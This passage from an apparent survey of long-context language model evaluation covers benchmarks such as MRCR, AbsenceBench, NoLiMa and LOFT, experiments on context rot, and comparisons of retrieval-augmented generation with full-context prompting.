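These prompts are short by current standards. At 128,000 tokens, an eighth of the usual window, most models scored below 50.

To find out which step was failing, Bertsch and colleagues reran the synthetic questions with the category printed beside each item. Scores rose by only 0.8 to 10.9 points. The models could categorize the messages well enough, but lost most of their points picking out the relevant ones and adding them up.

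Some models left many questions unanswered. Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they reply, and there is a limit on how much they can write in total. At 256,000 tokens, Gemini 3 Pro reached that limit on 45 percent of the synthetic questions, apparently because it labelled items one at a time, and each of those questions scored zero. GPT-5.2 often declined to answer, describing the task as impossible or intractable. It attempted 32 percent of the questions at that length and got 52.8 percent of those right, while GPT-5 attempted 83 percent and got 44.5 percent of those right. GPT-5.2 therefore answered about 17 percent of all the questions correctly, and GPT-5 about 37 percent. Someone relying on the counts may still prefer GPT-5.2, because GPT-5 gave more than twice as many wrong answers.

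A program could avoid the problem on the synthetic half by sending each message to the model separately and adding up the labels in ordinary code. Bertsch and colleagues concede this but reply that people who upload a file and ask a question do not work that way. The transcripts are harder to split because players discuss one spell over many turns and sometimes revise what happened. GPT-5 scored 16 to 18 points lower when it could run keyword searches over the transcript and write code, in up to five steps, than when it read one or two transcripts whole.

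Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 are about a year old, and current models would probably do better, given the pace of improvement on MRCR. The size of the gain is hard to guess because GPT-5.2's MRCR score was a poor predictor of its result here.

### Noticing what is missing

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can find what is missing from a document, as a lawyer might need to when checking whether someone took a clause out of a standard contract. It gives the model the original and a copy with about a tenth of the lines removed, and asks it to list the missing lines. For example, if the original sequence is 117, 121, 125, 129 and the copy is 117, 125, 129, the answer is 121. The 4,302 items include number sequences, poems and proposed changes to software. The lists are scored by F1 rather than recall alone, because a model could get perfect recall by copying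 out the whole original.

Although the prompts averaged only 5,000 tokens, the best of 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 71.2 percent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 69.6 percent and GPT-4.1 scored 49.3 percent. No model scored above 40 percent on the software changes.

Fu and colleagues tested whether models miss deleted lines simply because comparing two documents is laborious. They reversed the task for three of the models, inserting lines from Harry Potter books at the same rate instead of deleting lines. All three then had F1 scores close to 99.5 percent on poems, which rules out that explanation. On average, scores were 56.9 percent lower with deletions than with insertions.

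Fu and colleagues suspect that the attention mechanism makes deletions hard to detect, because a deleted line leaves no key for a query to match. When they put a marker reading "missing line" at each deletion, scores rose by 35.7 percent on average. This supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the marker provides a key to match and also reveals most of the answer.

Extra reasoning helped less, raising scores by 7.9 percent while adding about 8,000 tokens per question, more than the length of the prompt. The reasoning was often several times as long as the document, which suggests that the models were copying out the original line by line to check it. That method is sound but uses far more computation than a file-comparison program, which does the same check in a fraction of a second.

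Fu and colleagues ran these tests in mid-2025, and all the models they tested have since had successors. The result is still relevant to the requirement that a search system report when nothing is there, though the two skills differ. AbsenceBench supplies the original for comparison, whereas a user who asks whether any contract mentions arbitration has no original to compare against. The needle test gives some indication of how models handle that case. When researchers ran it in 26 languages and allowed for the possibility that there was no needle, many of the errors came from models wrongly reporting that there was none.

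### Questions about real documents

The remaining tests use ordinary documents and questions that need some understanding. These tests are the closest to what users do, but their scores are the hardest to interpret, because a model that answers wrongly may have failed to find the right passage or may have found it and reasoned badly about it.

Each question in AA-LCR, a test from Artificial Analysis, comes with roughly 100,000 tokens of text, with the evidence spread over several documents. Subquadratic reports 84.5 percent for Savant, averaged over three runs. It lists GPT-6 Luna at 84.2, Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 82.2, Claude Haiku 5.5 at 81.8 and Gemini Hydrogen at 72.3. The top four are within three points of one another, so the test is little help in choosing among them.

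LongBench v2 consists of multiple-choice questions about texts such as reports, novels and code, which range from 8,000 to 2 million tokens. Savant scores 68 percent, while guessing among the four options would score 25 percent.

Multiple-choice answers are easy to mark, but the options help the model by naming what to look for. The HELM comparison included a multiple-choice test on novels from a benchmark called ∞Bench. One question asks which dinosaur species is presumed to have attacked a character named Ernie. The test uses replacement names for the main characters so that a model cannot easily answer from its training. GPT-4.1 got 97 percent right. It scored 17.4 percent on summarizing novels, but that test counts word sequences shared with a reference summary, so a good summary in different words scores badly.

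GDP.pdf, by Surge AI, has 100 prompts with PDF files from fields such as insurance, law and finance. The tasks include isolating a clause in a nested exhibit and reconciling figures across quarterly filings. Experts wrote a list of conditions for each answer, and a model checks whether the answer meets them. On the strict measure, which requires an answer to meet every condition, Claude Fable 5 passed 29.8 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 24.9 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 16.7 percent.

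In Anthropic's own run, Mythos 5 met 72.7 percent of the individual conditions. The model gets most of each answer right but seldom all of it. Some of the missed conditions have more to do with difficulty reading the charts and dense tables in the files than with search. With Python and a tool for cropping images, the model met 87.6 percent.

### Why the scores are hard to compare

The companies' own figures did not allow a proper comparison of models, so Mai and Attia set out to make one. They found that developers had used different versions of the needle test and of MRCR. Google had tested Gemini 2.0 on an internal MRCR that outsiders could not run, and Meta did not specify which needle test it had used for Llama 4. HELM ran the same 100 items per task on every model, but it capped prompts at 128,000 tokens so that all of them could be included, and its scores stop in 2025.

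Scores on the same version of a benchmark aren't always comparable. The published figures for Claude Opus 4.6 on eight-needle MRCR v2 are 76, 78.3 and 93.0 percent. The last is from LLM Stats' *MRCR v2 (8-needle)*, a leaderboard that gives no prompt length and marks none of its eight entries as verified. The 93 percent most likely comes from a shorter prompt, but a reader who saw only that page would conclude that Opus 4.6 was nearly as good as GPT-6 Astra is at a million tokens.

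OpenAI's 96.3 percent is for prompts of 512,000 to 1 million tokens, while the 76 percent for Opus 4.6 is described as a score at 1 million. Scores fall with length, so including shorter prompts probably raises the scores of OpenAI's models a little. Roberts also warns against comparing token counts from different tokenizers, because the same count can represent substantially different amounts of text. A model tested "at 1M" may therefore have been given a much shorter text than another.

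Scoring rules differ too. Anthropic made two changes to GraphWalks. When no node qualifies, an empty reply is correct and now scores 1, whereas the published formula gives it 0. The prompt also now asks for nodes at exactly the stated depth, because the original wording could be read as including nodes at shallower depths. Both changes look like improvements, especially the first. But the GPT-5.5 figures in the same table come from OpenAI's announcement, so some of the gap between the two companies' scores may come from differences in scoring. OpenAI also reports the highest score a model reached at any reasoning setting, whereas Anthropic averages five runs.

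Missing scores and results that can't be reproduced also make comparison difficult. OpenAI's table includes three Claude models and a Gemini model but gives no MRCR scores for them. Subquadratic gives no competitors' scores for RULER at 4 million tokens, which is more than the usual million-token models can accept. Anthropic notes that outsiders can't reproduce its million-token GraphWalks results through its public service, because the problems exceed the service's limit. Anthropic also couldn't reproduce the scores Surge reported for Anthropic's models on GDP.pdf.

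It is safer to compare models within one company's table, such as GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra or Opus 4.8 with Mythos 5, because both models in each pair were given the same test under the same rules.

### Which abilities are near the ceiling

Finding one passage is nearly solved, even in prompts well beyond a million tokens. The best models are also close to solving two harder tasks that looked out of reach in 2025: picking one text from eight lookalikes and collecting every exact match for a name. The second task remains unsolved for most models. If precision and recall were equal, Opus 4.8's score of 83.3 on the parents task at a million tokens would mean it missed about one link in six.

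Finding all the contracts with an indemnity clause takes more than exact matching, because the clauses will be worded differently and the model has to judge each one. Oolong is closer to this task, and the best model's score on it fell from 91 at 8,000 tokens to 62 at 128,000. Even the strongest models do worse at combining several lookups than at single ones. At a million tokens, Mythos 5 scored 18 points lower at following links step by step than at listing a node's parents, and GPT-5.5 scored 13 points lower.

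The evidence that models can notice missing text is the weakest, because the scores are low and date from mid-2025. GPT-6 Astra's MRCR result is a reason not to assume that those scores still hold, but it isn't evidence that the problem has gone away, because a model can learn to tell eight riddles apart without getting better at spotting a missing line.

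## Why answers get worse as the prompt grows

Most scores on long-prompt tests fall as the prompt gets longer. Researchers call this context rot, a name that spread with Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), a study of 18 models. The drop doesn't prove that length is the cause, because longer prompts usually differ in other ways too. A longer GraphWalks prompt describes a larger graph, which makes the question harder. A longer set of contracts contains more clauses that resemble the one the user wants. To find the cause, researchers vary one factor and hold the others fixed.

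### Where the passage sits

Nelson Liu and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind, *Lost in the Middle*, in 2023. They gave models a question and a set of documents, only one of which held the answer, and moved that document from the start of the prompt towards the end. Models did well when it was near either end and poorly when it was in the middle, so accuracy plotted against position formed a U. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, later researchers found the same pattern when a model had to combine several facts, and a worse effect in languages other than English.

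The effect of position has largely disappeared on simple lookups. Chroma placed needles at 11 depths and found no notable difference between them. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3 percent on eight-needle MRCR, which also leaves little room for a position effect. Even if every lost point came from the middle third of the prompt, the score there would be 89 percent, assuming the requested texts were spread evenly.

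On harder tasks, models still do worse with evidence in the middle of the prompt. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), which tests how well models use long records of a person's activity, reports that performance was often lower for this evidence than for very recent or very old evidence. The comparison is rough because a preference that first appears early often recurs later, which may raise the scores for the oldest evidence.

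Large models reading ordinary text also tend to recall the end of the prompt nearest the question better than the far end, so a model can quote the last page perfectly and miss the first. Maharaj, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models*, saw this when they inserted fragments at different depths in long computer programs, particularly in COBOL, an old business language.

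### Whether the question shares words with the answer

*NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) is a needle test in which the question and the needle share almost no words. One needle states that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum, and the question asks which character has been to Helsinki. A model can answer only by connecting the museum with the city. Models did well on prompts under 1,000 tokens. At 32,000 tokens, 11 models scored less than half as high as on short prompts, and GPT-4o, one of the best, fell from 99.3 to 69.7 percent. Models that reasoned in writing before answering also struggled.

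Chroma pointed out that 72.4 percent of NoLiMa's questions need outside knowledge, such as where the Kiasma is, so the test measures knowledge as well as matching. To isolate the effect of wording, Chroma wrote eight needles for each of two questions, some close to the question and some distant, as measured by cosine similarity. In short prompts the models did well even on the distant needles, but as the prompts grew, accuracy fell faster for the distant needles than for the close ones.

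A plausible reason is that a looser match between question and passage gives the relevant tokens a smaller lead in attention score, so it takes less filler to outweigh them.

Small models still have this weakness. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that accuracy on NoLiMa fell from 36.7 percent at 4,000 tokens to 17.2 percent at 32,000 for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 30.6 to 4.0 percent for Qwen3-4B. On one-passage questions from RULER, both models lost only about ten percentage points over the same range. The paper's proposed method, which adjusts the position encoding to suit the question, raised Qwen2.5-7B's NoLiMa accuracy to 56.5 percent at 4,000 tokens and 29.1 percent at 32,000, so the model still lost nearly half its accuracy. These models have seven and four billion weights, and the leading models may do much better.

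### Passages that resemble the answer

In another of Chroma's tests, the question asks for the best writing advice that the writer got from a college classmate. The answer in the needle is to write every week. Chroma then added one to four distractors, including a tip from a college professor and a classmate's tip that the writer no longer believes in. A single distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the drop was larger in longer prompts.

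Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 tended to fail by saying they could find no answer, while the GPT models were the most likely to give a confident wrong answer. In a search system, the first error means missing a document that exists, and the second means returning the wrong one.

In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) kept the prompt length fixed, at up to 128,000 tokens, and changed only the filler around the passage containing the answer. Some filler was harmless, such as random Wikipedia passages or a repeated line about green grass. The rest consisted of Wikipedia passages that a BM25 search had returned for the question but that did not contain the answer. As the share of these search results rose from zero to 100 percent, accuracy dropped steeply at first and then levelled off. For Qwen2.5-7B on one set of questions, raising the share from zero to 10 percent caused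 58 percent of the total loss in accuracy.

Repantis, Gawde and colleagues at Meta (2026) made a similar comparison with very short prompts in *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*. They gave two small models 20 snippets of 50 words each, one of which held the answer. Phi-2 gave the exact answer to 52.5 percent of the questions with that snippet alone, and to 24.5 percent with 19 similar snippets added. Replacing 15 of the 19 with less relevant passages raised the score only to 30.5 percent. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 51.5, 22.0 and 26.5 percent under the same three conditions.

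The swap therefore recovered about a fifth of the loss or less. The four lookalikes still in the prompt may explain much of the rest, because the first few did so much harm in the experiment by Gao and colleagues, but this design cannot confirm that. The result also depended on snippet length, since Qwen's exact-answer score did not recover at all with 80-word snippets, which preserve more of the surrounding text.

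### How the text is arranged

Chroma also compared filler in its original order with the same sentences shuffled. All 18 models did better on the shuffled text, even though an inserted needle should stand out more in a coherent essay, where it interrupts the argument. Chroma suggests that structure affects how attention works over long inputs but offers no tested explanation.

*Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (Jain and Velingker, 2026) reports a much larger effect of arrangement in newer models. Each model was given a prompt of about 128,000 tokens, filled with some 26,000 random eight-letter strings, and had to find the one place where five strings in a row were in alphabetical order. Jain and Velingker added eight near misses, each a run of five in order except for one swapped pair, and either scattered them through the prompt or grouped them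 with the right answer. They repeated the test with words from real documents, in prompts of up to 365,000 tokens. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with each model's reasoning set to high.

| Prompt | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings, no near misses | 97 | 62 | 43 |
| Random strings, near misses scattered | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Random strings, near misses grouped | 98 | 70 | 64 |
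| Real words, no near misses | 61 | 36 | 6 |
| Real words, near misses scattered | 49 | 36 | 11 |
| Real words, near misses grouped | 93 | 68 | 56 |

The scattered and grouped versions have the same length and the same near misses, so only their arrangement can explain the gap. Jain and Velingker suspect that a cluster forms a distinctive region that the model finds quickly and then checks closely. With real words, scattered near misses did little or no harm.

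The test has a weakness as a measure of search because most failures came from models that used up their 16,000-token allowance for reasoning and answer. Raising the allowance to 128,000 tokens lifted GPT-5.4's score on the version without near misses from 62 to 92 percent. When Jain and Velingker then shortened the strings to fit 60,000 into a prompt with the same number of tokens, the score fell to 10 percent. The number of candidates a model has to check can therefore matter more than the number of tokens.

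### Length with the right passage in hand

Chroma's most practical comparison used 306 questions about long chat histories. Models received either the full history (about 113,000 tokens) or only the relevant parts (about 300 tokens), and every model did better with the short version. One question asked how many days passed between a gardening workshop and planting some tomato saplings. Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history did not give the dates, although it did. This comparison can't show whether a model failed to find the relevant lines or found them but failed to use them.

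Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effect of prompt length from that of failed retrieval in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They took short problems that models usually solve, including school mathematics, multiple-choice questions and programming exercises, and split each into evidence and a question. They put the evidence at the start of the prompt, one of the easiest positions to retrieve from, followed by filler and then the question.

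To rule out a failure to find the passage, researchers asked the model, in a separate request, to recite the evidence and the question word for word. One wrong character counted as a failure. With inputs of 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, about as many as in short prompts, but its accuracy in answering them was 24.2 percent lower than in short prompts.

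The essays used as filler in that test might have distracted the model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank spaces. In one problem, x1 is 100, x2 equals x1 and x3 is x2 plus 46. With 25,000 spaces before the question, the model repeated all three facts, worked out that x2 is 100, and then replied that it could not find x3 because it lacked the value of x2. When the evidence was next to the question but 30,000 spaces came before it, Llama still lost up to 20 percent and Mistral 7B up to 17 percent.

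Finally, they masked the filler so that the models could not attend to it. The models then attended to the same words as in the short version, but the question was 30,000 positions further from the evidence. Both models still did worse on every task, by 7.9 to 50 points.

The recital test shows that a model can find the evidence when asked to copy it, but not that the model looked it up properly while solving the problem. Du and colleagues also didn't run the test on the commercial models, which sometimes refused to recite. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 lost much less accuracy than the small models. With 30,000 spaces in the prompt, GPT-4o lost seven points on the mathematics problems and one on the multiple-choice questions, while Gemini gained six points on mathematics.

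As a remedy, they had the model write out the relevant evidence, then asked the question again in a new prompt containing only that evidence. With about 26,000 tokens of essays in the original prompt, this raised Mistral's score on the mathematics problems from 35.5 to 66.7 percent. GPT-4o gained at most four points on RULER's two-step questions.

### The case against length as a cause

*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Yinuo Liu, 2026) disputes the conclusion that Du and colleagues drew from masking. Each of Liu's prompts hid a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in filler and ended by asking for the river's code. The filler was either neutral (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence) or made of statements in the same form, some of which gave the river a different code.

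With 32,000 tokens of neutral filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the right code 96 to 99 percent of the time. When Liu masked the same filler, accuracy fell to between 48 and 54 percent. Liu attributes this drop to the long gap that masking leaves in the position numbers, not to prompt length, because such long gaps never occur in training.

Padding a prompt with white space may not be a fair way to test the effect of length either. On the multiple-choice questions, the same model scored 59.1 percent with no filler and 57.5 percent with 4,096 tokens of neutral text, but 36.0 percent with the same amount of white space.

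Liu did not test visible neutral text beyond 4,096 tokens on those questions, so longer text could still hurt reasoning. *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026) supports that possibility. Adding irrelevant text clearly lowered accuracy on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages, but accuracy stayed fairly stable on SQuAD, whose answers lie in one passage.

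### Competition, training and position signals

The most common explanation for context rot is competition for attention. All filler dilutes attention, but lookalikes, which score nearly as high as the right passage, dilute it much more. Gao and colleagues measured this in the retrieval heads of Llama 3.1 8B. The right passage scored 7 to 10 higher than harmless filler but only 2 to 3 higher than lookalikes. The average gap between the two kinds of filler was 5.83, so each lookalike token took about e^5.83, or 340, times as much weight as a harmless one. If lookalikes make up a tenth of the filler, they receive 34 / (34 + 0.9), or 97 percent, of the attention that goes to filler. The first few lookalikes therefore do most of the harm, and removing half of them helps little.

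Liu tested the same idea trial by trial. In 126,473 trials on five models, the share of attention on the right statement explained 35 to 58 percent of the variation in how far the model's probability for the right code fell. Prompt length explained 2 to 8 percent. Liu did not alter the attention to see whether accuracy changed, so the result shows only a correlation.

Another problem is that some of Liu's competing statements contradict the original. If a prompt gives the river two codes, nothing marks either as correct, so the best anyone can do is guess. An even guess would halve the probability of the original code, but with Qwen2.5-1.5B it typically fell to about a quarter. Statements about other things, such as the code of another noun, did almost no harm in prompts of up to 2,048 tokens, and every longer prompt with competing statements contained at least one contradiction. Liu's result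 is therefore mainly about contradictions, such as drafts of a contract that give different notice periods.

Another explanation is that training data contains few long texts, so models get little practice at using distant information. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) tested this by training Hunyuan-A13B further on long texts. At first, with prompts of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, the model assigned the right answer a low probability when the needle lay between 30 and 80 percent of the way through. More long-text training substantially reduced this weakness, which is direct evidence that training contributes to the position effect, at least in this model.

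A third weakness is that models can lose track of position when they copy long text. Chroma asked models to copy sequences of up to 10,000 words in which one word, such as "apple", was repeated throughout except for a single variant, such as "apples". Every model became less accurate as the sequence grew. Models placed the variant more accurately when it came early, and some kept writing the repeated word until they reached their output limit. Qwen3-8B drifted into unrelated sentences about needing a break and perhaps going to the beach.

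*Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro on copying strings made up of two different symbols, from 128 to about 4,000 symbols long. All three often failed, especially on longer strings. The text to be copied grew along with the prompt, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of input length. The paper found that repetition was a more specific cause, because accuracy fell as the strings became more repetitive in a separate test where every string was 1,000 symbols long.

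Wen and colleagues conclude that a model copies by finding an earlier match for the last few tokens and writing whatever came next there. A repetitive string contains many matches, so the model can continue from the wrong one. They then trained small models with a different position signal, which gives each token a row and a column so that copying means reading the token directly above. One-layer models with this signal copied strings up to 1,000 times longer than any they were trained on. Extra training on copying did not fix the problem in Qwen3-8B, which uses the ordinary signal.

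### How much remains in current models

The Decoder's *Yet another study finds that overloading LLMs with information leads to worse results* pointed out that Chroma makes a vector database, so it benefits if customers doubt that a model can search its own prompt. But researchers at Texas A&M University and Meta have since found the same effect of lookalikes in their own tests. The finding is also awkward for sellers of vector search, which often returns lookalikes.

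The more serious objection is the age of the models Chroma tested, the newest of which were GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, all from 2025. The closest tests of later models use different tasks but still show losses. *LOCA-bench* (2026) tested models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on tasks that use software tools, and average accuracy dropped quickly as the description of the working environment grew.

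Multiple-choice questions can hide a decline in accuracy as the prompt grows. Maharaj and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro about Java programs. When the questions listed possible answers, it scored 78.1 percent at both 32,000 and a million tokens. Without the options, its score fell from 64.0 to 53.5 percent.

Some losses that look like context rot have another cause. *ProgramDistill* (2026) gave nine models coding tasks that needed increasingly long chains of repairs. The success rate fell from 83.4 to 23.1 percent while the typical prompt grew from 47,500 to 107,500 tokens. But most of that growth came early, and the success rate kept falling after prompts had nearly stopped growing. Among runs with similar prompt lengths, models still did worse on tasks with longer chains, so length explains little of the fall.

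The best models find a single passage almost as well in a long prompt as in a short one. GPT-5.4's results on telling similar passages apart are probably out of date, since GPT-6 Astra does much better on MRCR. Following links step by step still gets harder as the prompt grows, as Claude Mythos 5's GraphWalks scores show, though part of the drop may come from the larger graph. GPT-5.5 was still unreliable at exactly copying strings that take up less than one percent of its window.

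## Reading everything compared with retrieving first

Context rot is a reason to give a model less text, but retrieval can leave out the passage with the answer. Since 2024, researchers have measured this trade-off by asking models the same questions twice, once with the whole collection in the prompt and once with only the passages selected by a retriever, the search component of a RAG system.

### How retrieval errors multiply

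A RAG system depends on its retriever finding the right passage and its model reading that passage correctly. Suppose the retriever finds any given passage 85 percent of the time, and the model answers correctly 95 percent of the time when it has the evidence. The system then correctly answers a question that depends on one passage about 81 percent of the time (0.85 × 0.95). If a question needs three passages and the retriever finds each one independently, the success rate falls to about 58 percent (0.85³ × 0.95).

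Suppose full-context prompting answers 75 percent of questions correctly, however many passages each question needs. The last column shows the recall a retriever would need for RAG to match that accuracy.

| Passages needed | RAG success at 85% recall | Recall needed to reach 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 79% |
| 2 | 69% | 89% |
| 3 | 58% | 92% |
| 4 | 50% | 94% |

Full-context prompting is less accurate than retrieving first on questions that need one passage, and more accurate on questions that need several. In practice, its accuracy would also fall as questions needed more passages, so it might not overtake retrieval until questions need a larger number of them.

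The calculation treats every retrieval miss as a failure, although a model might know the answer from training. Yeh and Li (2026), in *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, tested this with Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions that the model could answer without documents. When they added one passage that resembled the question but lacked the answer, the model got only 8.5 percent right. It declined to answer 61.8 percent and got the rest wrong. A version not trained to follow instructions still got 79.5 percent right. So for a chat model, it is usually correct to count a miss as a failure.

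The 95 percent figure for reading is probably too high. On questions that the chat model could not answer unaided, a relevant passage raised its accuracy to only 65.2 percent. Some of those passages contained just part of the answer, so misreading explains only some of the failures.

### LOFT and the first large comparisons

In *Can Long-Context Language Models Subsume Retrieval, RAG, SQL, and More?*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could replace the search system altogether. In their benchmark, LOFT, each set of questions shares one collection, which contains every passage that answers one of the questions, plus random passages that bring it up to 32,000, 128,000 or a million tokens. The passages are numbered, and the model must write the number of the right one. The researchers compared the model with Gecko, an embedding model built for retrieval, which searched the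 same passages.

When asked to name the relevant passage in 128,000 tokens of text, Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 77 percent across 13 sets of questions, GPT-4o 67 percent and Claude 3 Opus 65 percent. Gecko, which is specialized retrieval software, averaged 76 percent. When asked to answer the question instead, Gemini scored 53 percent, GPT-4o 48 percent and Claude 47 percent, compared with 52 percent for a RAG system. Gemini, a general-purpose model with no training for the task, therefore roughly matched specialized software.

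The models did much worse on databases, answering 38, 13 and 20 percent of the questions correctly when given whole databases as text. A system that writes formal database queries answered 65 percent correctly. On QUEST, where each question has several correct passages, Gemini scored 30 percent and Gecko scored 54 percent. Retrieval accuracy also declined as the collection grew towards a million tokens.

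The tie at 128,000 tokens is weaker evidence than it looks, because the filler was random passages, which do little harm to accuracy. The collections were also small; the one drawn from web search had 1,174 passages. When Gollapudi and colleagues later filled a million-token prompt with lookalike passages, both vector search and the models they tested lost most of their accuracy.

In *Retrieval Augmented Generation or Long-Context LLMs?* (2024), Zhuowan Li and colleagues compared the two approaches on nine sets of questions about real texts. Seven came from a benchmark whose texts average about 7,000 words, and the other two used texts of about 147,000 words. For RAG, they cut each text into 300-word chunks and gave the model the five best matches. On average, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 49.7 with the full text and 37.3 with RAG. GPT-4o scored 48.7 and 32.6.

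Gemini's lead was largest on the long texts. On multiple-choice questions about them, it scored 85.6 with the full text and 51.1 with RAG. GPT-3.5 Turbo did better with RAG on the same questions, scoring 43.7 compared with 34.5 for the full text, probably because its 16,000-token window could hold only a small part of each text.

The two approaches gave identical answers to 63 percent of the questions, and many of those shared answers were wrong. This suggests that many questions were hard for the models regardless of how much text they had.

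### How much text the retriever may pass on

Five chunks of 300 words are a tiny share of a 147,000-word text, so Li and colleagues varied the number of chunks. With more than 50, the scores for RAG and full text were similar. But 50 chunks come to 15,000 words, about twice the average text length in the shorter benchmark, so at that setting RAG often gave the model the whole text.

Comparisons between RAG systems have the same problem, because some systems pass much more text to the model. Laitenberger, Manning and Liu (2025), in *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models*, gave the competing systems equal token budgets and found that a well-tuned system with a single retrieval step matched systems with several stages. Some of the apparent benefit of complex retrieval may therefore come from the extra text.

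*LongBench v2* (2024) tested retrieval on multiple-choice questions about long documents, splitting the documents into 512-token chunks and varying how much text was retrieved. The best amount depended on the model. Qwen2.5 scored 4.1 points higher with 32,000 retrieved tokens than with the document filling its 128,000-token window. GPT-4o kept improving up to 128,000 retrieved tokens, but even then it scored 0.6 points lower than without retrieval.

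*LongR* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B on the same benchmark. The model scored 33.0 percent when it read the full documents and 34.6 percent when it read passages from one retrieval step. The gap is about eight of 503 questions, which could easily be chance. In the full-document run only, the model reasoned in writing before answering, which may have raised that score.

They then trained a version of the model to quote passages from the document while it reasoned. A second, fixed model estimated how predictable each quotation was with and without the document, and the reward grew with the difference. This favours quotations that could only have come from the text, such as a date or a rare name. The trained model scored 36.2 percent without retrieval. On documents longer than 128,000 tokens it scored 39.1 percent, about the same as the 39.8 percent that the untrained model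 reached with retrieval.

### Finding all the evidence

*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) measures how often retrieval finds everything a question needs. The test used 609 news articles, cut into 6,296 chunks, and 2,255 questions that each need two to four facts from different articles. The top 10 chunks from vector search held at least one needed fact for 82 percent of the questions, but all of the needed facts for only 19 percent.

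Three models then answered 50 of these questions using 4 to 200 retrieved chunks. For comparison, each model also received the full text of the articles containing the facts, mixed with 20 other articles. The models also had to cite supporting lines, but the table reports only answer accuracy.

| Text in the prompt | Questions with all facts present | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
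| 4 chunks | 14% | 58% | 42% | 38% |
| 10 chunks | 28% | 60% | 48% | 44% |
| 50 chunks | 58% | 72% | 70% | 64% |
| 200 chunks | 90% | 76% | 74% | 66% |
| Full articles | 100% | 86% | 82% | 78% |

The results only partly fit the simple multiplication. With 10 chunks, the retriever found 49.6 percent of the individual facts. If it found each one independently, it would have all the facts for 25 percent of two-fact questions and 12 percent of three-fact questions. The observed rate was 28 percent, so related facts turn up together somewhat more often than by chance. GPT-5 also answered 58 percent of the questions correctly when only 14 percent had complete evidence, so it must have answered many of them using partial evidence, knowledge from training or a lucky guess.

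At 200 chunks, the retrieved text is about 51,000 tokens, close to the 58,000 of the full-article prompt, but all three models still did worse with the chunks. Retrieval missed facts for a tenth of the questions, which may account for much of the gap. The chunks are also the passages most similar to the question, so they include many of the lookalikes that cause context rot. With only 50 questions, each answer changes a score by two percentage points, so these smaller gaps are uncertain. The larger gaps held up in a run with 200 questions, in which the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 88.5 percent with full articles, 52.5 percent with 10 chunks and 74.0 percent with 200.

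Banerjee and colleagues caution that the comparison favors the full-article prompt, which always contained the right articles, while the retriever had to find them among all 609. A user with no retriever would have to paste in the whole collection, about 1.2 million tokens, which is more than GPT-6 Astra accepts. The experiment therefore measures how much is lost by having to search, not how well a model would do with the whole collection in its prompt.

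They ran a more even comparison with research papers. Each question was about one of 11 papers, identified only by an author's surname or two or three words from its title. One prompt contained all 11 papers, and the other contained three paragraphs that a retriever had picked from them. On the 38 questions that could be answered from the papers, all five models did better with the full papers. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.70 out of 1, against 0.57 with the best retrieval method, and GPT-5 scored 0.61 against 0.55.

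Retrieval did better, however, on 12 questions that the papers do not answer, where GPT-5.5 scored 0.33 with retrieval and 0.08 with the full papers. Two of three open-weight models showed the same pattern on 50 such questions, while the third did better with the full papers. But models that lacked the right paragraph often replied that a question was unanswerable, and for these questions that reply was correct. With the simplest retrieval method, the five models also refused 24 to 40 percent of the questions that did have answers, compared with 13 to 18 percent with the full papers. A refusal from a RAG system is therefore poor evidence that the collection lacks the answer.

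### What chunks and vectors lose

A paragraph from the middle of a paper rarely repeats the paper's title or its author's name, so when a program embeds that paragraph alone, a question about "the Smith paper" has nothing in it to match. Banerjee and colleagues added each paper's title to its paragraphs before embedding them, and tested this on 200 questions and about 281 papers. The share of questions with all the evidence in the top 10 results rose from 43.5 to 61.0 percent, and GPT-5's score on the answerable questions rose from 0.47 to 0.61. GPT-5 scored 0.76 when given 11 full papers, but those 11 always included the right one.

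Representing documents as vectors limits which results a search can return, even with better chunks. Vector search compares only the directions of vectors. If they had only two entries, each document would be a point on a circle, and the two best matches for any query would always be neighbours on that circle. Forty-six documents form only 46 neighbouring pairs out of 46 × 45 / 2, or 1,035, possible pairs, so most pairs could never be the top two results for any query.

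Longer vectors let queries retrieve far more combinations of documents, but not every combination. By a standard result in geometry, vectors with d entries cannot separate every group of documents from the rest once the collection has more than d + 1 documents. With 4,096 entries and 5,000 documents, there are groups that no query can rank above all the other documents.

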